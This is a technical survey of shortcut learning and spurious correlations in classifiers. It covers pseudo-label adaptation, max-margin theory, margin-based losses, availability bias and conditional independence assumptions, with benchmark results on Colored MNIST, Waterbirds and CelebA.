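If the three conditions hold and the classifier in step 3 learns the pseudo-label probabilities correctly, the result approaches the best possible classifier for the new environment as the amount of unlabelled data grows.

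### Results

On the artificial data described earlier, where the maximum score was 90%, Stable Feature Boosting scored 89.2% and IRM scored 74.9%. On Colored MNIST, adaptation raised Stable Feature Boosting's accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, while a network trained on labelled test data scored 89.9%.

Another experiment varied how often colour agreed with the label at test time. In the table, "IRM with pseudo-labels" is a simpler alternative that updates the whole IRM-trained network using its own predictions as labels.

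| Agreement at test | Ordinary training | IRM | IRM with pseudo-labels | Stable Feature Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5% | 70.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 70.3% | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| 70% | 70.6% | 70.2% | 68.7% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 69.9% | 63.5% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 34.7% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| 10% | 16.4% | 69.6% | 87.2% | 88.7% |
| 0% | 7.6% | 69.4% | 98.2% | 98.9% |

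When colour agreed with the label between 30% and 70% of the time, Stable Feature Boosting gained little or nothing over IRM. This is expected, because in that range colour predicts the label less well than the digit does, even when the colour prediction is reversed. The simpler alternative came within two points of Stable Feature Boosting when colour was highly informative but did about 6 points worse than IRM when colour was random, so much of the theory's benefit comes from knowing when not to use the shortcut.

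Adapting without the correction or calibration raised accuracy from 70.6% to 78.0%. Adding the correction raised it to 83.4%, and calibrating the core predictor as well raised it to 84.9%. Repeating the procedure five times, using each round's combined predictions as the next round's pseudo-labels, gave 88.7%, although the theorem does not cover repeated rounds.

These Colored MNIST results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used labelled test-environment data to choose settings, as is common with this dataset. They also switched off the independence penalty, since they knew digit and colour were independent given the label.

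Gains were smaller on real images. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. The researchers trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, and adaptation added 2.1 to 2.9 points each time. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, Stable Feature Boosting scored 90.3% at detecting tumours, while ordinary training and IRM both scored 90.2%. There is little reason to expect the method to help when stable features offer no advantage over ordinary training.

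### A test that breaks the assumption

In another synthetic dataset, the core part C and the spurious part S were not independent given the label Y. C again predicted Y with 75% accuracy. S was a noisy record of whether C and Y differed, and the amount of noise varied between environments. Stable Feature Boosting still reached 88.6% accuracy, against 69.6% for IRM.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* offers two explanations. The test data may have violated the assumption only weakly, or the method may work under some condition weaker than full independence that has not yet been identified. To support the second explanation, the paper argues informally that the correction should usually improve on uncorrected pseudo-labels even when the accuracy of those labels varies with S.

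The raw inputs strongly violated the assumption. Among test examples with label 1, S was 1 in 90% of cases when C was 0, but in only 10% when C was 1. The network received both inputs, however, so it could learn a new feature, "C and S differ". This feature equals the label in 90% of test examples, and its errors do not depend on C, so it is independent of C given the label. The network may therefore have learned features that satisfied the assumption even though the inputs did not. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the learned features violate it.

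A hand calculation shows how that can go wrong. Suppose S matches C 90% of the time and has no other connection to the label. S is then right 70% of the time, and 70% of the pseudo-labels agree with it. The correction gives (0.70 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 130%, which the algorithm reduces to 100%. The combined classifier then always follows S, and its accuracy falls from 75% to 70%. An estimate far outside the range 0–100% suggests that the assumption may be false, although sampling error can also produce one.

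### Adapting with a few labels

A small number of labels from the new environment makes the problem easier. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, train a model whose logit in environment e is

fᵉ(X) = g(X) + Mᵉ h(X).

Here g is a stable predictor, h contains the unstable features, and Mᵉ is a linear map that the user refits in each environment. Only Mᵉ changes, so a few labelled examples can be enough to refit it.

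Jiang and Veitch assume that the label causes the features, and that environments differ only in an unobserved factor affecting both the label and the spurious part. From this they prove that if g depends only on the core part and h only on the spurious part, g and h must be independent given the label. Full independence is hard to measure, so they penalise correlation between g and h within each class. Stable Feature Boosting uses the same penalty.

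On the artificial data where independence held, ten test labels raised their method's accuracy from 74.8% to 89.3%, almost the same as Stable Feature Boosting achieved without any test labels. On their version of Colored MNIST, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 85.3%. An ordinarily trained network gained almost nothing from refitting its last layer on ten labels.

Jiang and Veitch's method did much worse on the artificial data that broke its conditional independence assumption. It scored 43.5% without labels and 64.2% with ten labels, both below IRM. The method relies on that assumption to separate stable from unstable features, whereas Stable Feature Boosting can use a separate stability penalty, which may explain why Stable Feature Boosting did better.

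### Practical demands and recent work

Stable Feature Boosting replaces test labels with a stable, calibrated predictor and a batch of unlabelled data from the new environment. Finding stable features is as hard here as it is for methods that discard the shortcut, and poor calibration can remove all of the benefit. Suppose the core predictor is right 75% of the time but always reports 90% confidence. For a shortcut value where the true probability of the positive label is 10%, the correction then returns 25%. This has a logit of −1.10, against 2.20 for the overconfident core prediction, so the shortcut never outweighs the core prediction and the combined classifier's accuracy stays at 75%.

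However, the theorem does not require S to have been available in training. The researchers suggest that a stable predictor of diabetes based on age and genetics could teach a model to use newly available glucose measurements without any new diagnoses.

More recent studies confirm that adaptation without labels is difficult when shortcuts are present. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested existing methods on three benchmarks with shortcuts, using little unlabelled data. Most generalised poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training. The paper attributes the poor results of pseudo-labelling methods to shortcuts that produce wrong labels, whose errors then spread through training. Stable Feature Boosting is designed to avoid this by taking its pseudo-labels only from the core part. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*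 (2025) cites an evaluation on ten datasets in which adding unlabelled data often gave no improvement over strong ordinary training, and derives conditions under which such data should help.

Gains are still possible on the standard benchmarks. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents DualTTA, which beat the next-best adaptation method in average accuracy across groups by 4.54 points on Colored MNIST, but by only 1.37 points on Waterbirds.

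## Blaming the learner rather than the data

In tasks like Waterbirds, where the core part of the input determines the label, a model could bring its training loss close to zero without using the background. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that models still learn shortcuts in such tasks because of how they are trained. They propose a different loss function, which needs neither group labels for the training data nor a model of the shortcut.

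### A perfect core feature

In their artificial data, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of d numbers:

x = (B × s, y, δ₁, ..., δ_{d−2})

The second number is the core feature, which equals the label. The first is the shortcut. Its sign s matches the label with probability ρ, and the factor B > 1 makes the shortcut larger than the core feature. The other numbers are random noise with variance 1. Core sufficiency and independence given the label both hold, and a classifier that uses only the second number makes no errors.

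Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier by logistic regression on 1,000 examples, with d = 300, B = 10 and ρ = 90%, then tested it with ρ = 10%. Its accuracy was 100% on the training data, with a loss of about 10⁻⁹, but under 40% on the test data. It was right on about 90% of new aligned examples and about 30% of new conflicting ones. It had classified the conflicting training examples correctly by using their noise, which doesn't help on new examples.

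A two-layer neural network also stayed below 40% on similar data. Penalising large weights, the usual remedy for overfitting, raised the linear classifier's test accuracy only to about 50% (in a version with d = 800), and stronger penalties made it worse. Because B is large, the shortcut needs only a small weight, so the penalty favours the shortcut.

### Why the maximum-margin solution uses noise

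The margin of an example is y × f(x), where f(x) is the model's output. It is positive when the model is right, and larger when the model is more confident. The logistic loss keeps falling as margins grow, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights even after the model has classified every training example correctly. Earlier research had proved that the direction of the weights then approaches the maximum-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1:

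minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Reaching a margin of 1 with the core feature alone takes a weight of 1, which makes the squared norm ‖w‖² equal to 1. With the shortcut, a weight of 1/B gives aligned examples the same margin with a squared norm of only 1/B². But it gives conflicting examples a margin of −1, so the noise must add 2 to the margin of each one.

The noise can supply this because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The product of a noise vector with itself is about d, while its product with another example's noise is typically only about √d in size. Adding a small multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights therefore raises that example's margin and barely changes the others. In effect, the model memorises the example. Memorising k conflicting examples this way costs about 4k/d, so the total is

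cost of shortcut plus noise ≈ 1/B² + 4k/d.

When B = 10 and there are 20 conflicting examples and 2,000 noise features, this figure is 0.05, compared with 1 for the core feature. Chance overlaps between noise vectors make it several times larger, but it stays well below 1.

The first theorem of Puli and colleagues makes this precise. Let w_s and w_c be the weights on the shortcut and the core feature. There are constants K₁, K₂ and N₀ such that, if

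n > N₀, 0 < k < n/10, d ≥ K₁ k log(3n) and B > K₂ √(d/k),

then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the maximum-margin solution has B w_s > w_c. The shortcut then outweighs the core feature, and accuracy on new conflicting examples is at most 50%.

A corollary shows that this can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. But the proof requires a K₁ in the thousands, so in that case it covers only data in which fewer than one example in ten thousand conflicts. It also does not cover the run with 1,000 examples. With about 100 conflicting examples and 298 noise features, using the shortcut plus noise would require a squared weight norm of roughly 1.35, more than using the core feature alone. The poor result in that run may be due more to how slowly gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution than to the solution itself.

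### Losses that even out the margins

A classifier that uses only the core feature gives every example the same margin. The second theorem proves the converse. If d < n and, for some b > 0,

yᵢ(w · xᵢ) = b for every training example i,

then with probability 1 the weights are w = (0, b, 0, ..., 0). Any weight on the shortcut would raise the margins of aligned examples and lower those of conflicting ones, and there are too few noise weights to cancel the difference exactly on every example.

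Puli and colleagues therefore use losses that rise again once a margin becomes too large. With m for the margin, σ for the function that turns a logit into a probability and L(m) = log(1 + e^−m) for the ordinary loss, the four versions are:

- **σ-damp:** L(m × (1 − σ(m/T))). The damped margin peaks at 0.278T, when m is about 1.28T.
- **σ-stitch:** L(m) up to a threshold u, and L(2u − m) above it.
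- **Marg-log:** L(m) + λ log(1 + m²).
- **Spectral decoupling:** L(m) + λm². Other researchers had proposed this one earlier, to stop features that a network learns early from holding back the rest.

On the artificial data, all four brought test accuracy to 100% or close to it. The table shows worst-group accuracy on three benchmarks. The first figure in each pair is for settings chosen using group labels in the validation set, and the second is for settings chosen using only class labels. Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast first train an ordinary model, use it to guess which examples conflict with the shortcut, and then use those guesses to train a second model.

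| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
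| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

The new losses did better than ordinary training in every case, and they clearly beat the two-stage methods when no group labels were available. With group labels for validation, their advantage was clear only on Waterbirds. Each figure averages two runs, and the standard deviation for ordinary training on CelebA was 9.4 points. The best Waterbirds score is well below the 91.4% that group DRO reached in its original tests, which used group labels for every training image.

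The second theorem does not explain these gains, because the networks had more parameters than training examples. In that case, many solutions have equal margins, and some of them use the shortcut.

### Geometric and statistical skew

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* had addressed the same question three years earlier. It considers tasks in which the core part predicts the label perfectly, the shortcut takes two values, and the two are independent given the label. In the simplest such task, the core feature and the shortcut are each ±1, which gives four kinds of point. The maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut in this task, however rare the points where the two features conflict, so a correlation alone is not enough to cause the failure.

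The paper identifies two further causes. The first, geometric skew, arises because separating many examples takes larger weights than separating a few. The paper observed this in image data without explaining it, and suggests that larger samples contain more of the difficult examples. A classifier can then save on weights by using the shortcut for the aligned examples and the core features only for the few conflicting ones. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the conflicting examples using core features, divided by the size needed to separate all examples that way. For a shortcut of ±1, the paper proves that its weight w_s in the maximum-margin solution satisfies

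1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an aligned example's margin by at least 1.2, so the model misclassifies any such example whose margin was 1. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

The data of Puli and colleagues have a geometric skew if the noise counts as a core feature, because small weights on the noise can separate a few examples but not all of them. Puli and colleagues object that a positive weight on the shortcut may do no harm, and give an example where test accuracy is still 100%. They prove the stronger result that accuracy on conflicting examples is no better than chance.

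Statistical skew concerns training that stops after a finite time. In the four-point task, suppose 90% of examples are aligned. The first steps of gradient descent increase the shortcut's weight in proportion to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With an exponential loss, the weight then settles near ½ log 9, or 1.10, where the gradients from aligned and conflicting examples cancel. The core feature's weight keeps growing, but only roughly in proportion to log t, where t is the training time. The shortcut's relative influence therefore shrinks like 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

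To isolate this effect, the paper made two copies of a set of images, one with an aligned shortcut and one with a conflicting shortcut, then duplicated the aligned copy until aligned examples outnumbered conflicting ones 10 to 1. Duplicates leave the maximum-margin solution unchanged, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the shortcut, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

A model can also fail when the shifted feature has no visible relation to the label. In one experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a minority had a green one, regardless of the animal. When every test image had a green tint, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 points. The paper traces this to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels.

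### Large models and memorisation

If memorising conflicting examples is part of the problem, models with more capacity to memorise should do worse. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in their 2020 paper on overparameterisation, the use of models larger than needed to fit every training example. They gave each group equal total weight in the loss and varied model size. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while the largest ones scored below 40%. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features scored 73.4%, compared with 57.6% for the best overparameterised model. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets.

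Their explanation is that training favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. A model that uses the shortcut must memorise the examples that conflict with it, whereas one that uses a noisy core feature must memorise every example that feature gets wrong, which can be many more. They prove that, under some conditions, a small linear model has worst-group accuracy above three quarters while a sufficiently large one has at most one third.

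Giving the rare groups more weight does not help a large linear model, because the weights do not affect the maximum-margin solution, whereas discarding aligned examples does. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, ten percentage points higher than the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting.

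Puli and colleagues disagree with this account on two points. First, it can't explain shortcut learning when the core feature is perfect. In the artificial data of Sagawa and colleagues, the core feature is noisy and the shortcut adds information, so even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut. Second, Puli and colleagues deny that overparameterisation is necessary, since their corollary covers models with fewer weights than examples. But their theorem still requires many more noise features than conflicting examples, so the model must have room to memorise those examples, though not the whole training set.

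### Predictivity and availability

The factor B makes the shortcut easier to use without making it more informative. Hermann and colleagues study this difference by separating a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They vary availability through amplification and nesting. Amplification multiplies a feature by a constant, and nesting passes it through layers of a random network, which a model has to undo to recover the feature.

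In the main experiments, the core feature was 90% predictive. The shortcut was no more predictive than that, but it was amplified more, which made it more available to the network. When the two were equally predictive, networks preferred the shortcut, and with enough amplification they preferred it even when it was less predictive. This bias, measured against the optimal classifier, grew with the depth of the network. It was also larger in networks with non-linear units than in linear networks, which were relatively unbiased.

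That last result is consistent with the findings of Puli and colleagues, whose linear classifier failed badly, because the data of Hermann and colleagues contain no noise features that a model could use to memorise examples, and the two classes overlap. Logistic regression then has a single best solution, and rescaling a feature only rescales its weight.

For very wide two-layer networks, Hermann and colleagues derive how sensitive the learned function is to each feature's availability. They prove that linear networks have no availability bias, while networks with ReLU units, a common non-linear type, have one. When two features are equally predictive, the bias always favours the more available one. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure, so the proof is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its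 size.

In images, a feature can be more available because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label, and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, relied more on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. On Waterbirds, the network used the background more than its predictivity justified. Enlarging the birds, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted.

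### Weight penalties in linear regression

Bombari and Mondelli analyse how a penalty on large weights affects reliance on a shortcut. Their model is linear regression in many dimensions, on data where core sufficiency holds. To measure reliance, they replace an example's core features with those of an unrelated example, written C̃, and check whether the output still follows the original label:

reliance = Cov(f(C̃, S), Y).

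Reliance on S is zero if the model ignores S. Without a penalty, expected reliance is zero as long as there are enough examples to determine the weights. With a penalty, it is generally positive. For example, suppose one core feature equals the target and one spurious feature has a correlation of 0.5 with it, and both have variance 1. Without a penalty, the weights are 1 and 0. Adding a penalty of strength 1 on the squared weights changes them to 0.47 and 0.13, because using both correlated features keeps the weights small.

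Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions on the data, the penalty that minimizes in-distribution loss lies in a range where reliance on the shortcut is positive and still rises with the penalty. Tuning the penalty for in-distribution performance therefore produces a model that uses the shortcut, even though the shortcut adds no predictive information beyond the core features.

They also find that models rely more on spurious features that are simple, meaning that they vary mainly in a few directions. When they made the backgrounds in CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks less simple, by evening out their variation across directions, the models relied on them less.

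Large models can behave as if they had a penalty when they have none. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for a model that applies p fixed random non-linear features to an input of 2d numbers and trains only the last layer on n examples. When p is large enough, its predictions match those of linear regression with penalty

λ̃ = (2d/n) × (μ̃²/μ₁²) + 2dλ/(μ₁²p),

where λ is the actual penalty, μ₁ measures the linear part of the non-linear function and μ̃ the rest. The first term remains when λ is zero. In simulations with d = 400 and n = 2,000, a strongly non-linear function gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the shortcut. With a nearly linear function the penalty was about 0.005, and reliance almost disappeared.

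### Large learning rates

The learning rate is the size of the steps that training takes. Barsbey and colleagues varied it on tasks with a perfect core part, usually training each network until it classified every training example correctly. Conflicting examples made up only 2.5% of the training data in Colored MNIST (here with ten classes) and in Double MNIST, where the left digit is the core part and a brighter digit on the right is the shortcut. They made up 10% in MNIST-CIFAR, which pairs a photograph with a digit as the shortcut. Higher learning rates reduced reliance on the shortcut in nearly all combinations of dataset and network. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy over the range of learning rates. The shortcut is uninformative in the test data for every row except the last.

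| Dataset and network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST, ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA, Swin Transformer (worst group) | 40.9% | 48.2% |

On Colored MNIST, the learning rate mattered most for the larger networks, so comparing model sizes at a single learning rate could easily overstate the harm from larger size.

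Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. Networks tend to pick up the shortcut first, and large steps then make their outputs grow quickly. Suppose a two-class model follows the shortcut with a logit of 1 on every example, and 2.5% of examples conflict with the shortcut. The conflicting examples then make up about 10% of the total loss. At a logit of 5 they make up 95%, so they dominate the next updates and push the model away from the shortcut. This resembles reweighting by a bias-only model. Consistent with this explanation, the networks in which conflicting examples reached the largest share of the loss during training also had the highest test accuracy.

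Puli and colleagues had suggested another explanation, that large learning rates and weight penalties help by keeping the margins even. In their CelebA experiments, varying the two changed the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points. Barsbey and colleagues tested the explanation by dividing the average loss on aligned examples by the average loss on conflicting ones. This ratio should move closer to 1 if large learning rates even out the margins. On Double MNIST it fell from 9.5 × 10⁻³ at a low learning rate to 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ at a high one, and on Colored MNIST it also fell slightly. Even margins therefore cannot be the general reason why large learning rates help.

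### When the shortcut adds information

These explanations concern models that use a shortcut more than the best classifier would. They don't provide a fix when the best classifier uses it too. Puli and colleagues limit their argument to tasks where the core part determines the label, and note that CivilComments may not be such a task because some of its comments are ambiguous.

Their losses cannot remove an informative shortcut. Each is a function of the margin alone, so the output that minimises the expected loss for a given input depends only on the probability of the label given that input. If the shortcut changes that probability, it also changes the best output. In the earlier example, where the core part is right 75% of the time and the shortcut 90%, a flexible model trained on enough data with any of the four losses would choose the shortcut's label every time.

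## Whether core and spurious parts are really independent given the label

Product training, Stable Feature Boosting and the rule for adding logits all assume that the core part C and the spurious part S are independent given the label Y. This assumption holds for some ways of generating data but not others.

### Four ways data can arise

In some data, the label causes both parts. Pneumonia clouds the lungs in a chest X-ray (C), and hospitals often scan very sick patients in bed with a portable machine, which leaves its own marks on the image (S). If pneumonia affects the two separately, then among patients with pneumonia the clouding doesn't help predict which machine was used, so C and S are independent given the label. They can also be independent given the label when the label doesn't cause S. Barsbey and colleagues draw S from a separate "bias label" that merely correlates with Y, and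 independence still holds because C depends only on Y.

The result changes if the core part causes the label and a hidden factor U affects both the label and the shortcut. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (2024) treats a hidden common cause as the general source of spurious correlations. Two coins show what happens. Let C and U be fair coins with values 0 and 1, let Y be 1 if either coin is 1, and let S equal U. There are four equally likely outcomes:

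| C | S (= U) | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Over the whole table, C and S are independent. Among the three outcomes with label 1, C is 1 in two, S is 1 in two, and both are 1 in only one. Therefore

P(C=1, S=1 | Y=1) = 1/3, but P(C=1 | Y=1) × P(S=1 | Y=1) = 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

If the label is 1 and C is 0, then S must be 1, because the label is 1 only when C or S is 1. If C is 1, the label is 1 whatever S is, and S is 1 only half the time.

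The core part can also influence the shortcut directly. Gulls live by the sea, so a bird's species affects the background in ways that the label "waterbird" does not capture. *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) considers both this structure and one in which the core part affects the shortcut only through the label. Independence given the label holds only in the latter. (Stable Feature Boosting did well on artificial data with a direct influence, but possibly because its network could learn features that satisfied the assumption.)

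In their work on reward models, Ng and colleagues also allow core features to influence spurious ones. They define core features as those independent of an observed marker of the shortcut. A drawback is that if the marker is the measured length of a response, thoroughness would not count as a core feature, because it makes responses longer.

Finally, the correlation can come from how examples are selected. Suppose a website keeps most photographs of waterbirds on water and few of those on land. If the chance of keeping a photograph depends only on the label and the background, selection changes how common each background is within a class but doesn't create any dependence between bird and background there. But if the editors prefer gulls at sea and don't mind where a mallard is, selection also depends on C, and bird and background are no longer independent within the class.

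### What a wrong assumption costs

The error from adding logits has an exact formula. For each class y, let

r_y = log [P(C, S | y) / (P(C | y) × P(S | y))].

This is positive for combinations of C and S that are more common in the class than independence would predict. Bayes' rule then gives

logit P(Y | C, S) = logit P(Y | C) + logit P(Y | S) − logit P(Y) + (r₁ − r₀).

The usual sum leaves out r₁ − r₀. If the dependence is the same in both classes, these two terms cancel and the sum is still correct. They don't cancel in the coin example. When C and S are both 0, the label is certainly 0, but the sum is 0 + 0 − log 3, which gives label 1 a probability of 25%.

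When S is an exact copy of a core part that is right 75% of the time, adding their logits gives 90% confidence, as calculated earlier. The decisions stay the same, but the average logarithmic loss rises from 0.56 to 0.65.

Product training harms the main model more. The bias-only model takes S as input and already gives the correct odds of 3 to 1, so the product matches those odds only if the main model assigns 50% to each label. The main model therefore has nothing to learn, and used alone it is right half the time, although the core part predicts the label correctly 75% of the time.

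In the earlier example where S matches C 90% of the time and is right 70% of the time, the main model that does best in training always chooses the label that C indicates. Its accuracy is still 75%, but its confidence is 56% when S matches C and 87.5% when it doesn't. Product training is meant to prevent this dependence on the shortcut. The main model behaved similarly in the Dependent test of product training, where it learned to correct for the bias-only model's errors.

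### Counterfactual invariance

If independence given the label can fail, it may also be the wrong requirement to place on a model. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, approach this through stress tests, which alter something irrelevant in an input, such as the gender of a sentence's subject, and check whether the prediction changes. Let X(s) be the input as it would have been if the spurious attribute had had the value s. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

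f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all values s and s′.

Ordinary data contain only one version of each input, so this condition is hard to check directly. But a counterfactually invariant predictor can use only the parts of the input that the attribute does not affect, and its predictions inherit any independence that those parts have. Veitch and colleagues use this to derive which independence the predictions must satisfy:

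| Causal direction | Source of the link between Y and S | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Hidden common cause or selection | f(X) ⊥ S given Y |
| Input causes label | Hidden common cause | f(X) ⊥ S |
| Input causes label | Selection | f(X) ⊥ S given Y |

The last row also requires that the rest of the input provide no further information about the label once the core part and the attribute are known. Two labels for the same text can have different causal directions. A reviewer chooses a star rating and then writes a review to match it, so the rating causes the text. Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes that label.

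In the coin example, a predictor that outputs C is counterfactually invariant, and its output is independent of S. But among examples with label 1, it always outputs 1 when S = 0 and does so only half the time when S = 1. It therefore violates separation, and a penalty that enforces separation would push training away from this predictor.

A predictor can meet the right requirement without being invariant to S. Suppose C is a fair coin independent of S, and a predictor outputs 1 when C and S differ and 0 otherwise. It outputs 1 half the time for either value of S, so its output is independent of S. Yet changing S while holding C fixed reverses every prediction. Silva (2024) makes the general point about fairness in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. For any predictor that is statistically independent of a protected attribute, one can describe a world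 that fits the data and in which the predictor is not counterfactually fair.

*Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) proves that no single independence requirement is valid for all these structures. The paper tests the choice of requirement on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys, after making the lighting depend on the type of toy. The table gives accuracy in a new environment.

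| The model's output must be independent of lighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each environment | 76.2% |
| Within each class | 79.7% |
| Within each class and environment | 85.4% |

The difference between the last two rows is probably due to pooling, which can create dependence. If one hospital has sicker patients and a different scanner, severity and scanner are correlated among all patients with the disease, even if they are independent within each hospital.

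These results support matching the penalty to the causal structure. But Kaur and colleagues built the correlation themselves, so they knew the structure, and their image experiments did not include a hidden common cause. They also show that when core features vary between environments, one can't tell from the observed data which structure produced the correlation, so that knowledge has to come from another source.

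### Where the benchmarks stand

Waterbirds was built so that the core and spurious parts are nearly independent given the label. A bird's chance of getting a water background depends only on its label, so gulls and mallards have the same chance. Colored MNIST also satisfies the assumption, as its table of counts showed. Success on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a method will work where the assumption fails.

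Natural photographs are less likely to satisfy this independence assumption, because one label often covers several subtypes that can differ in both their core and spurious features. "Waterbird" covers both gulls and mallards. "Pneumonia" covers mild and severe cases, and the severe ones are more likely both to show heavy clouding and to need a portable scanner. In CelebA, "not blond" covers black hair, grey hair and baldness, which are probably not equally common among the men and women pictured.

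*Salient ImageNet* (2021), which identifies core and spurious features in natural photographs, does not assume they are independent given the label. Its formal definition uses core sufficiency instead, and the paper warns that this definition is incomplete because there may be other confounding factors.

In text, the core part C and the spurious part S may overlap. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) contrasts the words "Titanic" and "not". The film's title can be associated with positive reviews, but it does not affect their sentiment. The word "not" correlates with contradiction in inference datasets partly because the people who wrote the examples often negated the premise. But a reader needs the word to understand the sentence, so it belongs to both C and S. If it occurs in some examples of a class and not in others, C and S cannot be independent within that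 class.

### Training models to be independent

A method can also try to create independence between learned features, whatever the data are like. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, train a small model and a large one together. They expect the small model to learn the shortcuts, and at test time they use the large model alone. The combined prediction is

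softmax(log f_large + log f_small + log P(Y)),

where each f is a model's output with the base rate of the labels left out. The training loss is the loss of this combined prediction plus 0.2 times the small model's own loss. The second term encourages the small model to learn whatever it can.

To make the two models independent given the label, the method adds a simple classifier on top of each model's features. For every batch, it refits each classifier separately to predict the label as well as possible, so neither can adjust to the other. As in product training, evidence that both models use counts twice and raises the loss, so training tends to remove it from one of them.

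Clark and colleagues tested the ensemble with and without this constraint. The table shows accuracy on shifted data. The last column gives results for product training with a bias-only model designed for the known shortcut.

| Test | Ordinary training | Ensemble, no constraint | Ensemble with constraint | Known shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, coloured background | 67.8% | 78.8% | 81.2% | 84.6% |
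| Digits, coloured patch | 58.5% | 69.4% | 74.3% | 73.0% |
| VQA-CP | 57.7% | 37.3% | 66.1% | 70.3% |
| MNLI Hard | 75.6% | 77.2% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| HANS | 61.0% | 64.3% | 64.4% | 67.9% |
| Animals, misleading backgrounds | 78.4% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 87.7% |

MNLI Hard contains the sentence pairs that a model given only the hypothesis gets wrong. The constraint made a large difference on VQA-CP, the test with questions about images, but raised scores by less than half a point on the two text tests and lowered them by a point on the animal photographs. Clark and colleagues suggest that it failed on the photographs because the network could classify nearly all its training images correctly, which leaves the refitted classifiers without a well-defined best solution. This may limit the method's use with large networks, since many can fit all their training data.

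The VQA-CP result also shows a drawback of forcing the models to be independent given the label. Both models could learn that "How many" questions need a number as the answer, but the constraint may leave this knowledge in the small model, which is absent at test time. Clark and colleagues therefore let the small model rule out very unlikely answers. This raised accuracy to 68.4% with the constraint and 59.1% without it, so the constraint's advantage fell from 29 points to 9.

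None of these gains shows that the core and spurious parts of the data were independent. The constraint acts on learned features, and it could help or hurt whether or not those parts were independent.

Another approach is to measure the dependence given the label and add it to the loss as a penalty. This is difficult because training batches are small, so each class has few examples in a batch. If the label is continuous, almost no two examples share the same value. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, address this with a regression that predicts features of S from Y. They fit it before training and keep the residuals, the variation in S that Y does not explain. During training, they penalise any relation between these residuals and the network's representation of the input. With sufficiently rich features, the measure is zero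 exactly when the representation and S are independent given Y.

### Testing for independence

He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* that when the label takes only a few values, one can group the examples by label and run an ordinary independence test within each class. For example, one can shuffle S among the examples of a class many times and check whether the original data show more dependence than the shuffled versions.

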